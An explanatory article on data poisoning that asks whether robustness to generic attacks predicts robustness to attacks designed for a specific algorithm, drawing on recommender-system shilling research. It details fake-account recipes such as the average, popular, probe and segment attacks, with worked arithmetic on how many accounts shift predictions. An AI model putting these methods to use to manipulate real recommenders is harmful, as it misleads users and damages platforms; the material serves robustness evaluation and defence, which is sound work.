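# Does robustness to generic data poisoning predict robustness to attacks designed for a specific learning algorithm?

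## What a poisoning test measures

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. NIST also lists later attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and systems that process text.

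Researchers usually test a system's resistance to poisoning by simulating an attack. They add poison made by a known recipe to a clean dataset, retrain the model and measure how much its behaviour changes. Many of these recipes don't depend on how the model learns, but an attacker who knows the learning algorithm can design poison for it. The question is whether a system that scores well against the fixed recipes will also score well against poison designed for its algorithm.

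Recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from many people's ratings, are an early example. Anyone who can register accounts on such a system can submit false ratings. *Model-Based Collaborative Filtering as a Defense Against Profile Injection Attacks* (Mobasher, Burke and Sandvig, 2006) examined recommenders that sort users into groups before making predictions. Work from that period suggested that standard fake accounts harmed these systems less than they harmed older ones, which compare users one by one. *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* (Cheng and Hurley, 2009) replied that the systems had looked robust because nobody had yet attacked their specific weaknesses, and it designed fake accounts that did.

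### The attacker's goal, budget and knowledge

Poisoning attacks differ in which inputs they are meant to affect. What NIST calls availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs until it is unusable. Targeted poisoning changes the output on only a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker must later add the trigger to an input to get the effect.

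*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) defines the goals of an attack on a recommender as quantities to maximise. An availability attacker maximises the total squared change in the predicted ratings of items users have not yet rated. An integrity attacker maximises a weighted sum of the predicted ratings of chosen items over all genuine users, with positive weights for items to promote and negative weights for items to demote. The recommender literature calls these "push" and "nuke" attacks. An attacker can also combine the two goals, promoting one film while penalising every other change in predictions, so that the manipulation leaves little trace.

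The poisoning budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker may add or change. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, start from n clean examples and let the attacker add εn more, where ε is a fraction such as 0.03. They don't let the attacker change existing examples, reasoning that most systems keep taking in new data from outside, whereas changing old records would require breaking in first. In a recommender, it is natural to count the budget in fake accounts. An attack through fake accounts is called shilling or profile injection, and the ratings from one fake account are called an attack profile. Li and colleagues limit three things: the number of fake users as a share of the genuine ones, the number of items each fake user may rate, and the range of each rating. On MovieLens 100K, a public dataset of 943 users that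 appears in much of this research, a budget of 1% allows nine or ten fake accounts. A claim of robustness should include the budget, since an attacker with enough accounts can outvote the genuine users.

Poisoning tests also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries. A grey-box attacker falls in between, knowing for instance the algorithm but not its fitted parameters. Both Li and colleagues and Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge. They appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. Secrecy is unreliable because a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details.

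### Generic, algorithm-specific and defence-aware attacks

A generic attack is a fixed recipe that uses no knowledge of how the learning algorithm under test works. The standard recommender examples are the random attack, which fills each fake account with ratings scattered around the overall mean, and the average attack, which uses each item's own mean instead. In *Towards Robust Recommendation*, a review of the field, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) write that such attacks are quick, need few resources and work against many kinds of recommender. They also describe the attacks as imprecise, so they often do less damage than an attacker could.

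An algorithm-specific attack is designed around how one algorithm, or one family of algorithms, turns data into a model. The designer works out which step of the computation a false example can influence and builds the example for that step. Cheng and Hurley (2009) did this in a companion paper for recommenders based on factor analysis and on k-means clustering. A defence-aware attack, which much of the literature calls an "adaptive attack", also accounts for any protection around the algorithm, such as a filter that deletes suspicious accounts before training.

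Whether an attack is generic depends on the algorithm it is used against. The average attack suits a recommender that looks for similar users, because an account full of average ratings resembles many users. The attack therefore incorporates a rough guess about how that recommender works, but not about how a matrix-factorisation model works. An attack designed for one algorithm becomes generic when used on another, so a test suite can be well matched to some of the systems in a comparison and badly matched to others.

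The grade of an attack is also distinct from the attacker's knowledge of the data. The full average attack requires the mean rating of every item the fake accounts will rate, but no knowledge of the algorithm. Conversely, an attacker without access to the real model can train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, design the poison against it, and hope that the effect transfers.

Researchers use the word "targeted" in two senses. For NIST, a targeted attack aims at the model's output on a few chosen examples, and for Cheng and colleagues it aims at a chosen item. But when Cheng and Hurley write of attacks "targeting" model-based algorithms, they mean attacks designed for those algorithms. An attack can be targeted in either sense without being targeted in the other. Someone who uses the random attack to promote a single film is pursuing a targeted outcome with a generic method. Li and colleagues'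 availability attack isn't aimed at any particular item, but they compute it from the equations of the recommender it is meant to damage. An attack aimed at a particular output is more clearly called a "targeted-outcome attack", and one designed for a particular learner an "algorithm-specific attack". A system's record against targeted-outcome attacks is no evidence about algorithm-specific ones if every attack in that record came from a fixed recipe.

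### How the recommenders turn ratings into predictions

A fake account might fool one recommender and barely affect another, depending on what each does with the account. Lam and Riedl's 2004 paper on shilling puts the choice of recommender algorithm first among the open questions about what might determine how well an attack works. The algorithms fall into two broad classes. Memory-based recommenders predict directly from the stored ratings, while model-based recommenders first fit a more compact model to the ratings and predict from that.

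**User-based nearest neighbour** is memory-based. To predict how Anna would rate a film, the algorithm measures how similar her past ratings are to those of every other user, commonly by Pearson correlation, and selects the most similar users who have rated the film. The prediction is Anna's own average rating plus a weighted average of her neighbours' deviations from theirs:

p(u, i) = r̄(u) + Σ s(u, v) × [r(v, i) − r̄(v)] / Σ |s(u, v)|

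Here r(v, i) is the rating that neighbour v gave item i, r̄(v) is v's average rating, and s(u, v) is the similarity between u and v. A fake account affects Anna's prediction only if it gets into her neighbourhood, so its ratings have to resemble hers. It then has a weight equal to its similarity to Anna.

**Item-based nearest neighbour** compares columns of the rating table instead of rows. Two films are similar if the people who rated both tended to rate them alike, and the algorithm predicts Anna's rating of a new film from her own ratings of the films most similar to it. Because the algorithm doesn't look for users similar to Anna, a fake account can affect her predictions only by changing which films count as similar, for example by giving top marks both to the promoted film and to films she already likes. Accounts designed to resemble an average user are not especially good at this.

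Clustering recommenders are model-based. They sort users into segments, average the profiles in each segment, and predict from the segments closest to the user receiving the recommendation. Mobasher, Burke and Sandvig studied two versions. One uses k-means, which assigns each user to the nearest of k centres, and the other uses probabilistic latent semantic analysis, which gives each user a probability of belonging to each of several hidden groups. Averaging over a large segment dilutes false ratings. If Anna's neighbourhood holds 15 genuine accounts that rate a film 3 and five fake ones that rate it 5, and all accounts count equally, the average is 3.5. If the same five fakes are in a segment with 100 genuine users who rate the film 3, the average is about 3.1. This protection depends on fakes being few relative to genuine users in the segments used for the prediction, and an attacker who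 understands how the system groups users can try to influence which segments the fakes join.

**Matrix factorisation**, also model-based, gives each user u a short list of numbers x(u) and each item i a list y(i) of the same length, and predicts the rating as their inner product, x(u) · y(i). One can think of the numbers as hidden tastes and hidden qualities, though nobody assigns them a meaning beforehand. In the version that Li and colleagues attack, the algorithm chooses all the lists together so as to minimise

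Σ [r(u, i) − x(u) · y(i)]² + 2λ₁ Σ ‖x(u)‖² + 2λ₂ Σ ‖y(i)‖²

where the first sum runs over the ratings that users have actually given and the λ terms keep the numbers small. A common method holds the item lists fixed while it solves for the users, then holds the users fixed while it solves for the items, and repeats. Fake users get lists of their own, which matter to nobody. Their ratings reach genuine users through the item lists, which everybody shares: when the algorithm solves for y(i), every account that has rated item i contributes a term to the equation, fake accounts included. Because the equation is explicit, an attacker can differentiate it and work out how a small change in a fake rating would move the predictions for real people.

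### Prediction shift and hit ratio

Prediction shift is the average change that an attack causes in an item's predicted rating. If p(u, i) is the prediction for user u before the attack and p′(u, i) the prediction after it, then over N test users

prediction shift of i = (1/N) × Σ [p′(u, i) − p(u, i)]

and researchers usually average the result again over many attacked items. A successful push attack gives a positive number and a successful nuke attack a negative one.

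People who use a recommender see a short list of suggestions and rarely a predicted rating, which is the reason for a second measure. Hit ratio is the share of users whose top-N list contains the attacked item (N being here the length of the list, often ten):

hit ratio of i = (number of test users whose top-N list contains i) / (number of test users)

It needs a baseline, since the item may have been on some lists before the attack.

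An attack can score high on prediction shift and low on hit ratio, or the reverse. Suppose a site predicts that every user would rate an obscure film 2.0, and a film needs about 4.5 to make the top ten. An attack that raises the prediction to 3.5 has a prediction shift of 1.5, which is large on a five-point scale, but a hit ratio of zero. An attack that raises another film from 4.4 to 4.6 has a shift of only 0.2 but puts the film on every list. Prediction shift is also an average, so a shift of 0.2 may mean that every user's prediction rose by 0.2, or that one user in ten saw a rise of 2 and the others saw none. A seller of horror films would much prefer the second result if those users were the horror fans. A finding that an algorithm is robust therefore holds only for the measure, attack and budget used in the test. In classification, the usual counterpart to these measures is the attack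 success rate, the share of attempts in which the poisoned model gives the attacker's chosen output.

### What a test result bounds

Fix a learning algorithm together with any defence that filters its data, a clean dataset, a budget and a measure of harm. Let V* be the greatest harm that any poison within the budget can do. Let V_G be the greatest harm that any attack in a particular test suite did, with every attack keeping to the same budget. The suite's attacks are some of the allowed ones, so the worst of them cannot exceed the worst of all. Let U be an upper limit that somebody has proved for V*. Then

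V_G ≤ V* ≤ U

The test gives V_G, the left-hand side. A high V_G shows that the system can be harmed, because one successful attack is enough to establish that. If V_G is low, V* could still be anywhere from V_G up to U. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so withstanding a known set of attacks doesn't rule out failure against a new one. If a paper reports the average harm over its suite instead of the maximum, its figure is an even weaker lower bound on V*.

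When nobody has proved a tighter bound, the only available upper bound U is the limit set by the rating scale. The invented numbers below concern two recommenders, A and B, and a film whose average predicted rating is 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so no attack can raise it by more than 2. V_S is the greatest harm done by the algorithm-specific attacks that researchers have designed.

| Recommender | V_G (generic suite) | V_S (algorithm-specific) | V* (true worst case) | U (best known limit) |
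|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0, the end of the scale |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2, by proof |

No experiment can measure V* directly. A tester with only the generic suite sees 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, and would choose A. Someone who also knows the limits can place A's worst case between 0.2 and 2.0 and B's between 0.9 and 1.2. B is then the better choice for a cautious buyer, even before anyone has designed an attack for either.

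The gap between the damage done by the strongest known attack and the upper limit on damage can be small. Steinhardt and colleagues studied a classifier that separates handwritten ones from sevens, behind an idealised filter that knows the true centre of each class. Even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, they found no attack that pushed test error above 4%, and they computed an upper limit of 7%. That limit is approximate because it rests on two assumptions about the data. Still, an attack result close to a proved limit is much more informative than the same result alone, because it shows that a better attack could do little more damage.

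Wide gaps also occur. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) studies attacks that alter a model's inputs after training rather than its training data, but the same reasoning applies to poisoning. One model lost almost no accuracy under an attack transferred from another model, but its accuracy fell to 0% under the strongest attack. Since accuracy cannot go below 0%, the strongest attack established the exact worst case, and the transferred attack had caused almost none of that loss.

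The inequality places both V_S and V_G below V* but does not order them, and a clumsy algorithm-specific attack may well do less harm than a good generic one. It is logically possible that systems that resist generic attacks also tend to resist designed ones, even without a theorem connecting the two. Only experiments that run both kinds of attack on the same systems can show whether this happens. They need to keep the data, the budget and the measure of harm the same, or a difference in scores may not come from the attack's design.

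### Level and ranking

A generic test might predict an algorithm's level of robustness, so that if fixed recipes shift its predictions by 0.2, attacks designed for it will shift them by not much more. Or it might predict only the ranking, so that an algorithm that does better than its rivals against fixed recipes will also do better when each faces attacks designed for it.

A generic test can correctly predict either the size of the harm from designed attacks or the order of the algorithms without predicting the other. Suppose generic attacks shift two recommenders by 0.2 and 0.5, and designed attacks shift them by 0.6 and 1.5. The order is the same, but the harm is three times as large. If this pattern held across many algorithms, the two kinds of test would correlate perfectly, so a high correlation alone does not justify quoting the generic figure as a safety margin. Now suppose the generic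 shifts are 0.50 and 0.52 and the designed shifts are 0.55 and 0.51. The generic figures are close to the designed ones but the order reverses, though with differences this small the reversal hardly matters. In the table above, both predictions fail for A, because its generic score was far too low and its lead over B disappeared.

An engineer choosing between two algorithms can use a test that gets their levels of robustness wrong, as long as it ranks them correctly. But a company that tells customers or a regulator that its system tolerates 3% fake accounts needs the level itself to be right, and knowing that a competitor's system would do worse doesn't help.

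The early recommender studies made claims of both kinds, sometimes without separating them. The claim that model-based recommenders are more robust than memory-based ones is about ranking. Cheng and Hurley question the evidence for it, since the comparison was lopsided if the attacks used were suited to memory-based systems. The ranking may still be right, because a model-based system could remain harder to attack even when the attacks are designed for it. Part of the ranking also has some theoretical support. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) combines proofs with experiments and finds that nearest-neighbour algorithms are highly open to manipulation, while two mathematically defined classes of algorithm, linear and asymptotically linear, are relatively robust. A ranking with this kind of support depends much less on which fake accounts the experimenters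 tried.

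## Fixed attack recipes against recommender systems

The standard shilling recipes differ in which items each fake account rates and what ratings it gives them. An attack profile divides a site's catalogue into four parts. The target item, which the attacker wants to promote or demote, gets the highest or lowest rating on the scale. The attacker includes selected items for a particular reason, such as their popularity. Filler items, which the attacker usually picks at random, make the account resemble an ordinary user's. The profile leaves all other items unrated.

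The filler size is the share of the catalogue that each fake account rates. MovieLens 100K contains 1,682 films, so a filler size of 3% means about 50 ratings per account. The attack size is the number of fake accounts as a percentage of the number of genuine ones.

### Four recipes and the knowledge they need

| Recipe | Selected items | Ratings of filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
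| Random | None | Random, around the mean of all ratings | The overall mean and spread |
| Average | None | Random, around each item's own mean | The mean rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few very popular items, with the top rating | As in the random attack | Which items are popular, and the overall mean |
| Love/hate | None | The top rating | Nothing |

The first three recipes can promote or demote an item, while the love/hate attack is mainly for demoting one. None of them requires access to individual ratings. The average attack needs the most information, but Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, point out that MovieLens and the Internet Movie Database both display average ratings. An attacker can also reduce the work by using the same small set of filler films in every fake account, though this makes the accounts easier to spot.

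The bandwagon attack avoids most of this research by relying on common knowledge of which films are popular. A few blockbusters receive a large share of all ratings, so an account that rates them highly has films in common with many users. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues found in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that the bandwagon attack is nearly as effective as the average attack.

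On MovieLens 100K, the love/hate attack lowered the predictions of a user-based recommender almost twice as far as the average attack did. This is probably partly because user-based prediction uses the difference between a neighbour's rating and that neighbour's own average. A love/hate account that gives 50 films a 5 and the target a 1 has an average of about 4.9, so its rating of the target deviates by −3.9. An average-attack account with a mean of 3.6 produces a deviation of only −2.6. The reversed version of love/hate, which gives the fillers the lowest rating and the target the highest, promoted films less effectively than even the random attack. The ranking of the recipes by strength therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to promote or demote a film.

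### How fake neighbours move a prediction

Williams and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small bookshop. Alice has rated four books, and the system predicts her opinion of a fifth from the one reader whose ratings correlate best with hers. That reader has a correlation of 0.94 with Alice and gave the book a 2, so the system predicts a 2. The attacker, Eve, adds three fake readers who all give her book a 5. One of them has a correlation of 1.00 with Alice and becomes her nearest neighbour, so the prediction rises to 5.

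Real systems use more neighbours, commonly 20. Suppose that Anna and all her neighbours have an average rating of 3, that the neighbours have equal weight, and that the genuine ones all give a certain film a 3. The prediction for Anna is 3. If ten of the 20 neighbours are fake accounts that give the film a 5, the prediction becomes

3 + [10 × (3 − 3) + 10 × (5 − 3)] / 20 = 4

The fake accounts' share of the neighbourhood determines the shift, and that share can be far larger than their share of all users. Ten fake accounts are about 1% of the 943 users in MovieLens 100K but half of Anna's neighbourhood.

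The average attack puts fake profiles in more users' neighbourhoods than the random attack does, because most people's tastes partly follow the general opinion of each film.

### User-based and item-based recommenders

Lam and Riedl ran the random and average attacks against two carefully tuned nearest-neighbour recommenders, one user-based and one item-based. They used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 MovieLens users. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts (0.3% to 1.3% of the number of genuine users) and tried to promote or demote 22 films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each. Each fake account rated every film in the catalogue because the recommenders gave little weight to similarities based on few shared ratings.

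The prediction shifts for the promotion attacks, in points on a five-point scale, were:

| Attack | Fake accounts | User-based | Item-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Random | 100 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Average | 25 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| Average | 100 | 1.30 | 0.47 |

A hundred average-attack accounts affected the item-based recommender about as much as 25 random-attack accounts affected the user-based recommender. When Lam and Riedl tried to demote films on the item-based system with the random attack, predictions for those films rose slightly, for reasons they couldn't explain.

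They also counted how many of the 22 films appeared in each user's top 40, a length they chose because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens went no further. On the user-based system, 100 average-attack accounts raised the count by about 1,900% from an average of 0.57. On the item-based system, the same attack raised it by 117% from an average of 0.24, while 100 random-attack accounts raised it by 229%. The random attack barely moved the item-based predictions, but it put more of the promoted films on people's lists than the average attack did. Measuring only prediction shift would therefore have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order for an attacker who wants to get films onto those lists.

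Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based recommenders, partly because these appeared more resistant to shilling. However, they had included the item-based algorithm to see how an attack that works against user-based systems would do against a somewhat different one. The item-based figures are therefore evidence about how well a user-based attack transfers, not about what an attacker could achieve by manipulating item similarity directly. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that existing attacks covered a fairly narrow part of the possible range and mostly targeted user-based nearest neighbours or closely related algorithms. They also expected attacks designed for a particular algorithm to need fewer resources for the same effect.

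### Clustering

Mobasher, Burke and Sandvig (2006) ran the average attack against their two clustering recommenders, one based on k-means and the other on probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA). Both had considerably smaller prediction shifts than nearest neighbours, and their ordinary accuracy was only slightly worse. With 30 segments, the mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and actual ratings) was 0.75 for PLSA and 0.76 for k-means, against 0.74 for nearest neighbours.

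Clustering weakens the average attack by averaging twice. Take the ten fake accounts that moved Anna's prediction from 3 to 4. Accounts made from one recipe resemble each other, so a clustering algorithm tends to put most of them in the same segment. Suppose all ten join a segment in which 20 genuine users have given the film a 3. The segment's average for the film rises to

(20 × 3 + 10 × 5) / 30 ≈ 3.67

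If the system combines ten segments with equal weight, as many as Williams and colleagues used with PLSA, and the other nine still have an average of 3, the prediction is

(9 × 3 + 3.67) / 10 ≈ 3.07

The same fakes that caused a shift of 1 under nearest neighbours now cause a shift of 0.07. A fake account can no longer influence Anna just by resembling her. It has to change the average of its segment, and that segment has to be one the system uses for her.

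Consulting more neighbours did not give a nearest-neighbour system the same protection in Lam and Riedl's experiments. A reviewer of their paper suggested that 20 neighbours were too few and let fakes crowd out the genuine users, so they repeated some experiments with 500. The differences were very small, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack overall. This is probably because only people who have rated a film can act as neighbours for it. Eleven of the 22 target films had fewer than 100 genuine ratings, so 100 fake accounts outnumbered the genuine raters however many neighbours the system consulted.

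Clustering also has this problem to some degree. A segment can contribute to a prediction only if somebody in it has rated the film. In the example, nine untouched segments diluted the effect of the corrupted one, but for a new or obscure film, the segment with the fakes might be one of only two or three with any ratings. With two segments of equal weight, the prediction in the example would be 3.33 instead of 3.07. An average over many films can hide such cases, and the makers of new films are among those with the most to gain from promotion.

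### Association rules

In *Robustness of collaborative recommendation based on association rule mining* (2007), Sandvig, Mobasher and Burke tested a recommender that looks for combinations of items instead of similar people. It treats each user's profile as a set of liked items and uses an algorithm called Apriori to find sets that occur together often. The support of a set is the share of all profiles that contain it:

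support(X) = (number of profiles containing every item in X) / (number of profiles)

From the frequent sets the system derives rules of the form "people who like the items in X also like item i". The confidence of a rule is the share of profiles containing X that also contain i:

confidence(X ⇒ i) = support(X together with i) / support(X)

To recommend an item to Anna, the system finds the rules whose left-hand side consists of items she likes, then recommends the item on the right-hand side of the rule with the highest confidence. An item that isn't in any sufficiently frequent set never appears in a rule, so the system can't recommend it to anyone.

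The average attack had almost no effect on this recommender. At attack sizes below 15%, about 0.1% of users were recommended the attacked item, compared with 80–100% under nearest neighbours. Sandvig and colleagues also found that the recommender was about as accurate as nearest neighbours.

The way the attack builds its profiles explains much of this result. Every fake account rates the promoted film highly, but the accounts scatter their other ratings across so many films that few useful combinations become frequent. Suppose each fake account picks 3% of the catalogue at random as filler. The chance that it rates both films in a particular pair, such as *Alien* and *Jaws*, is about 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. An attack size of 15% on MovieLens 100K means about 141 fake accounts, and on average only 0.13 of them would rate both films. The attack therefore adds almost no support for a rule that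 leads from *Alien* and *Jaws* to the promoted film.

The scattering helps against a user-based recommender because it lets the fakes resemble different people. But an attacker who knew that the system counts combinations would have no reason to scatter the ratings and could put the same few popular films in every account. The 0.1% figure thus depends heavily on a feature of the recipe that any informed attacker would change.

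The minimum support gives some protection regardless of the attack recipe. Suppose a system required a support of 20% (an invented figure) and ten genuine users of MovieLens 100K liked an obscure film. Even if 141 fake accounts also liked it, only 151 of 1,084 profiles would contain it, or about 14%, and the film would stay out of every rule whatever else the fakes rated. The threshold also keeps out genuine new films and niche films. The association-rule recommender had lower coverage than nearest neighbours, meaning it could make recommendations in fewer cases.

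### What the comparison can support

On the same films and users, and at equal attack sizes, the clustering and association-rule systems were much harder to manipulate with the standard recipes than nearest neighbours. They were also only slightly less accurate, so an operator who expects attackers to copy these recipes has a good reason to choose one of these two systems.

The experiments can't show how much of this gap would remain if the attacks suited each algorithm equally well. Averaging over segments and requiring a minimum support would each hinder any attacker somewhat, but the average attack suits a system that searches for similar users.

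Williams and colleagues adapted the attacks to each algorithm only by choosing, for every pairing of attack and recommender, the filler size that caused the largest prediction shift. This makes the comparison fairer than a test with one fixed filler size, but it changes only how many films each fake account rates. It doesn't change which films the fake accounts rate together or how closely those accounts resemble each other, which are the features that matter to an association-rule or clustering recommender. Their claim that PLSA was more robust "against all identified attack profiles" is accurate as worded, since it covers only the attacks that researchers had devised by then.

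Tests on MovieLens 100K also can't show whether clustering would keep its advantage where most users have rated very few items. The dataset contains only people who have rated at least 20 films, which gives a clustering algorithm plenty of information about each of them. In a shop where most customers have rated one or two products, the segments could be much less stable, and a group of fake accounts with 50 ratings each might shape them more easily.

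The researchers had reason to be cautious at the time. Item-based recommenders had also done well against the random and average attacks, and this led Mobasher, Burke and their colleagues to design the segment attack, which manipulates item similarity directly.

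## Attacks written for one recommendation algorithm

The segment attack is one of several that researchers designed by hand in the 2000s. They started from how a recommender computes its predictions and looked for ratings that would shift those predictions the most. They often ran the average attack on the same recommender, which makes it easier to see how much the design added to the attack's effect.

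### The popular and probe attacks on user-based recommenders

The popular attack exploits two details of the user-based nearest-neighbour formula. The formula compares users by Pearson correlation, which measures whether their ratings rise and fall together and ignores how high the ratings are. It then bases its prediction on how far each neighbour's rating is from their own average, instead of on the rating itself.

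In a "popular attack", each fake account gives the promoted film a 5 and otherwise rates only well-known films, with a 2 for those the public likes more and a 1 for those it likes less. Suppose Anna has rated four of the well-known films 5, 4, 3 and 2, in line with general opinion, and a fake account has rated them 2, 2, 1 and 1. The correlation between their ratings is 0.89, so the fake account has a good chance of becoming Anna's neighbour even though it gave low marks to the films she enjoyed.

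The low marks also increase the effect of the 5. An account with 99 ratings split between 1 and 2 and a single 5 has an average of about 1.5, so its rating of the promoted film deviates by about +3.5. For an average-attack account with a mean of 3.6, the deviation is only +1.4. Suppose that Anna's own average is 3, that ten of her 20 neighbours are fake, that all 20 have equal weight, and that the genuine ones rated the film at their own averages. Her predicted rating is then

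popular attack: 3 + (10 × 3.5) / 20 = 4.75

average attack: 3 + (10 × 1.4) / 20 = 3.7

If a film needs about 4.5 to reach her top ten, only the popular attack gets it there.

The probe attack gets its information from the recommender itself. The attacker opens an account, rates a few well-known films and asks for recommendations. The recommended films and their predicted ratings reflect the opinions of that account's neighbours. By copying these films and ratings into the fake accounts, the attacker makes those accounts resemble real users without researching anyone's tastes.

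In one experiment, all three attacks used fake accounts equal to 2% of the genuine users, and every fake account rated 100 films. The probe attack started from ten films picked at random from the 100 most often rated. The popular attack put the promoted film in the top ten for 65% of users, the probe attack for 34%, and the average attack for 3%. The average-attack accounts rated the 100 most often rated films, so most of the gap between 65% and 3% must come from the ratings they gave rather than the choice of films.

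Someone who had run only the average attack at this size would have badly underestimated the harm. The experiment covered only one algorithm, so it couldn't show whether the ranking carried over. Researchers also adapted the attack to similarity measures other than Pearson correlation, and none of those measures made the recommender robust.

### The segment attack on item-based recommenders

Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, tested the segment attack on a recommender that used adjusted cosine similarity, which subtracts each user's average from that user's ratings before comparing two items i and j:

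sim(i, j) = Σ [r(u, i) − r̄(u)] × [r(u, j) − r̄(u)] / √( Σ [r(u, i) − r̄(u)]² × Σ [r(u, j) − r̄(u)]² )

The sums run over users u. An account adds most to the numerator when it rates both films far above its own average. In a segment attack, each fake account therefore gives the highest rating to the promoted film and to a few films that the target audience likes, and the lowest rating to its filler films.

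Suppose an account gives a 5 to the promoted film and to five horror films, including *Jaws*, and a 1 to 50 fillers. Its average rating is about 1.43, so its ratings of the promoted film and *Jaws* are each 3.57 above average, and it adds 3.57 × 3.57 ≈ 12.8 to the numerator of their similarity. If it rated the fillers about 3.6 instead, its average would be 3.75 and it would add only 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.6. The ratings of 1 also make the promoted film less similar to the fillers, because the account rates the promoted film above its average and the fillers below it.

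An item-based algorithm predicts a user's rating from their own ratings of similar films, so the attack affects users differently. If it makes *Alien*, *Jaws* and *Psycho* the films most similar to the promoted one, the algorithm will predict a rating between 4 and 5 for a horror fan who gave them 4s and 5s. It will predict a rating near 2 for someone who gave them 2s, who will probably never be recommended the film. This can suit the film's producer, since viewers who dislike horror might otherwise complain about the recommendation and expose the attack.

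The design grew out of the less practical favourite-item attack, in which the attacker builds a separate set of accounts for each person, containing films that person is known to like. Mobasher and colleagues replaced the individual with a group whose tastes are easy to guess. Their test segment was people who had given a 4 or a 5 to at least three of five films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. They promoted 50 films in turn and confirmed the results with a second segment based on Harrison Ford's films.

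With an attack size of 1%, the segment attack put the promoted film in about 30% of top-ten lists, apparently counting only the horror fans. One published figure for the average attack is also 30%, but it covers all users and an attack size of 10%. In the plot in Mobasher and colleagues' own paper, the average attack stays below about 3% even for lists of 50 films. On either figure, the segment attack did at least as well among its intended audience with a tenth of the accounts. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, and some of the difference may come from which users were counted.

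The attack worked better on people who liked more of the chosen films. It had the largest effect on those who liked three of the five horror films, but the effect was also strong for those who liked only two.

The average attack's results on item-based recommenders were therefore a poor guide to how much harm a well-chosen group of users could suffer. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) concludes that both user-based and item-based algorithms are highly vulnerable to specific attacks, and suggests that hybrid systems, which combine several ways of recommending, may be more robust. Item-based systems may still be harder to attack than user-based ones, however. The popular attack reached 65% of all users of a user-based system at an attack size of 2%, while the segment attack reached about 30% of horror fans on an item-based system at 1%. The comparison is imperfect because the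 attack sizes and audiences differ.

An attack designed for an algorithm can also do worse than a generic one. The reverse bandwagon attack was designed to demote items on item-based systems. Each fake account gives low ratings to the target and to widely disliked films, so that the system associates the target with those films. In a test with 25 disliked films per account, the attack was effective but lowered predictions slightly less than the average attack did. Its main advantage was that it required much less knowledge of the ratings. Researchers have more reason to publish a designed attack that succeeds than one that fails, so the published cases can't show how often designed attacks beat generic ones.

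### The segment attack and association rules

The association-rule recommender in *Robustness of collaborative recommendation based on association rule mining* withstood the average attack because the fake accounts scattered their ratings. In a segment attack, every fake account contains the same combination of films. If 141 accounts like *Alien*, *Jaws* and the promoted film, all 141 add to the support of that set.

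The system's minimum support then determines how many accounts the attacker needs. With n genuine users and k fake ones, the fakes alone give their combination a support of k / (n + k). To reach a minimum support of s, they must satisfy

k ≥ n × s / (1 − s)

For the 943 users of MovieLens 100K and a minimum support of 10%, the attacker needs 105 accounts, an attack size of about 11%. If the minimum support is 20%, the attacker needs 236 accounts, or 25%. The attacker needs fewer accounts if some genuine users already like the whole combination, but few do when it includes an obscure film.

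The attacker's rule also needs high confidence, because the system recommends the item whose rule has the highest confidence. Suppose 200 genuine users like both *Alien* and *Jaws*, and none of them has rated the promoted film. With 105 fakes, the rule from those two films to the promoted one has a confidence of 105 / 305, or 34%, and a rule for another horror film may easily have a higher one. If the attacker picks a more unusual combination that only 50 genuine users like, the confidence rises to 105 / 155, or 68%. But the rule then applies to only those 50 people, so the attacker has to give up reach to gain confidence.

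These calculations use invented thresholds and aren't experimental results, but they suggest that the near-zero harm from the average attack is a poor predictor of the harm once an attacker has enough accounts to pass the threshold. The algorithm could well keep its favourable ranking, since an attack size of 11% is far larger than the 1% or 2% that was enough against nearest-neighbour systems.

### Diverse profiles against clustering

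The PLSA recommender, which uses clustering, was also more robust than nearest neighbours against the segment attack, which seemed a harder test than the average attack. But the segment attack exploits item similarity, which PLSA doesn't use in the same way, so it too was built for a different algorithm.

In *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, Cheng and Hurley argued that earlier attacks had missed the weaknesses of model-based recommenders. To support this claim, they attacked recommenders that cluster user profiles. These recommenders tend to confine similar fake accounts to one cluster. Detection researchers had found that PLSA put all or most of the accounts from a strong attack in a single cluster. Cheng and Hurley made the fake accounts differ from one another so that they would spread across clusters.

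An invented example shows what the attacker gains. Suppose a recommender has 25 segments, each with four genuine users who gave a film a 2, and an attacker adds 50 accounts that give it a 5. If all 50 join the same segment, that segment's average becomes

(4 × 2 + 50 × 5) / 54 ≈ 4.78

and the other 24 stay at 2. A prediction that combines ten segments with equal weight, including the corrupted one, is (9 × 2 + 4.78) / 10 ≈ 2.28. Users whose ten segments don't include it still have a prediction of 2. If two fakes join each segment, every average becomes

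(4 × 2 + 2 × 5) / 6 = 3.0

and so does everyone's prediction. The attacker has added the same 50 ratings of 5 in both cases. In the first case most of them are wasted, because after the first 20 or so accounts each further 5 barely raises an average that is already above 4.

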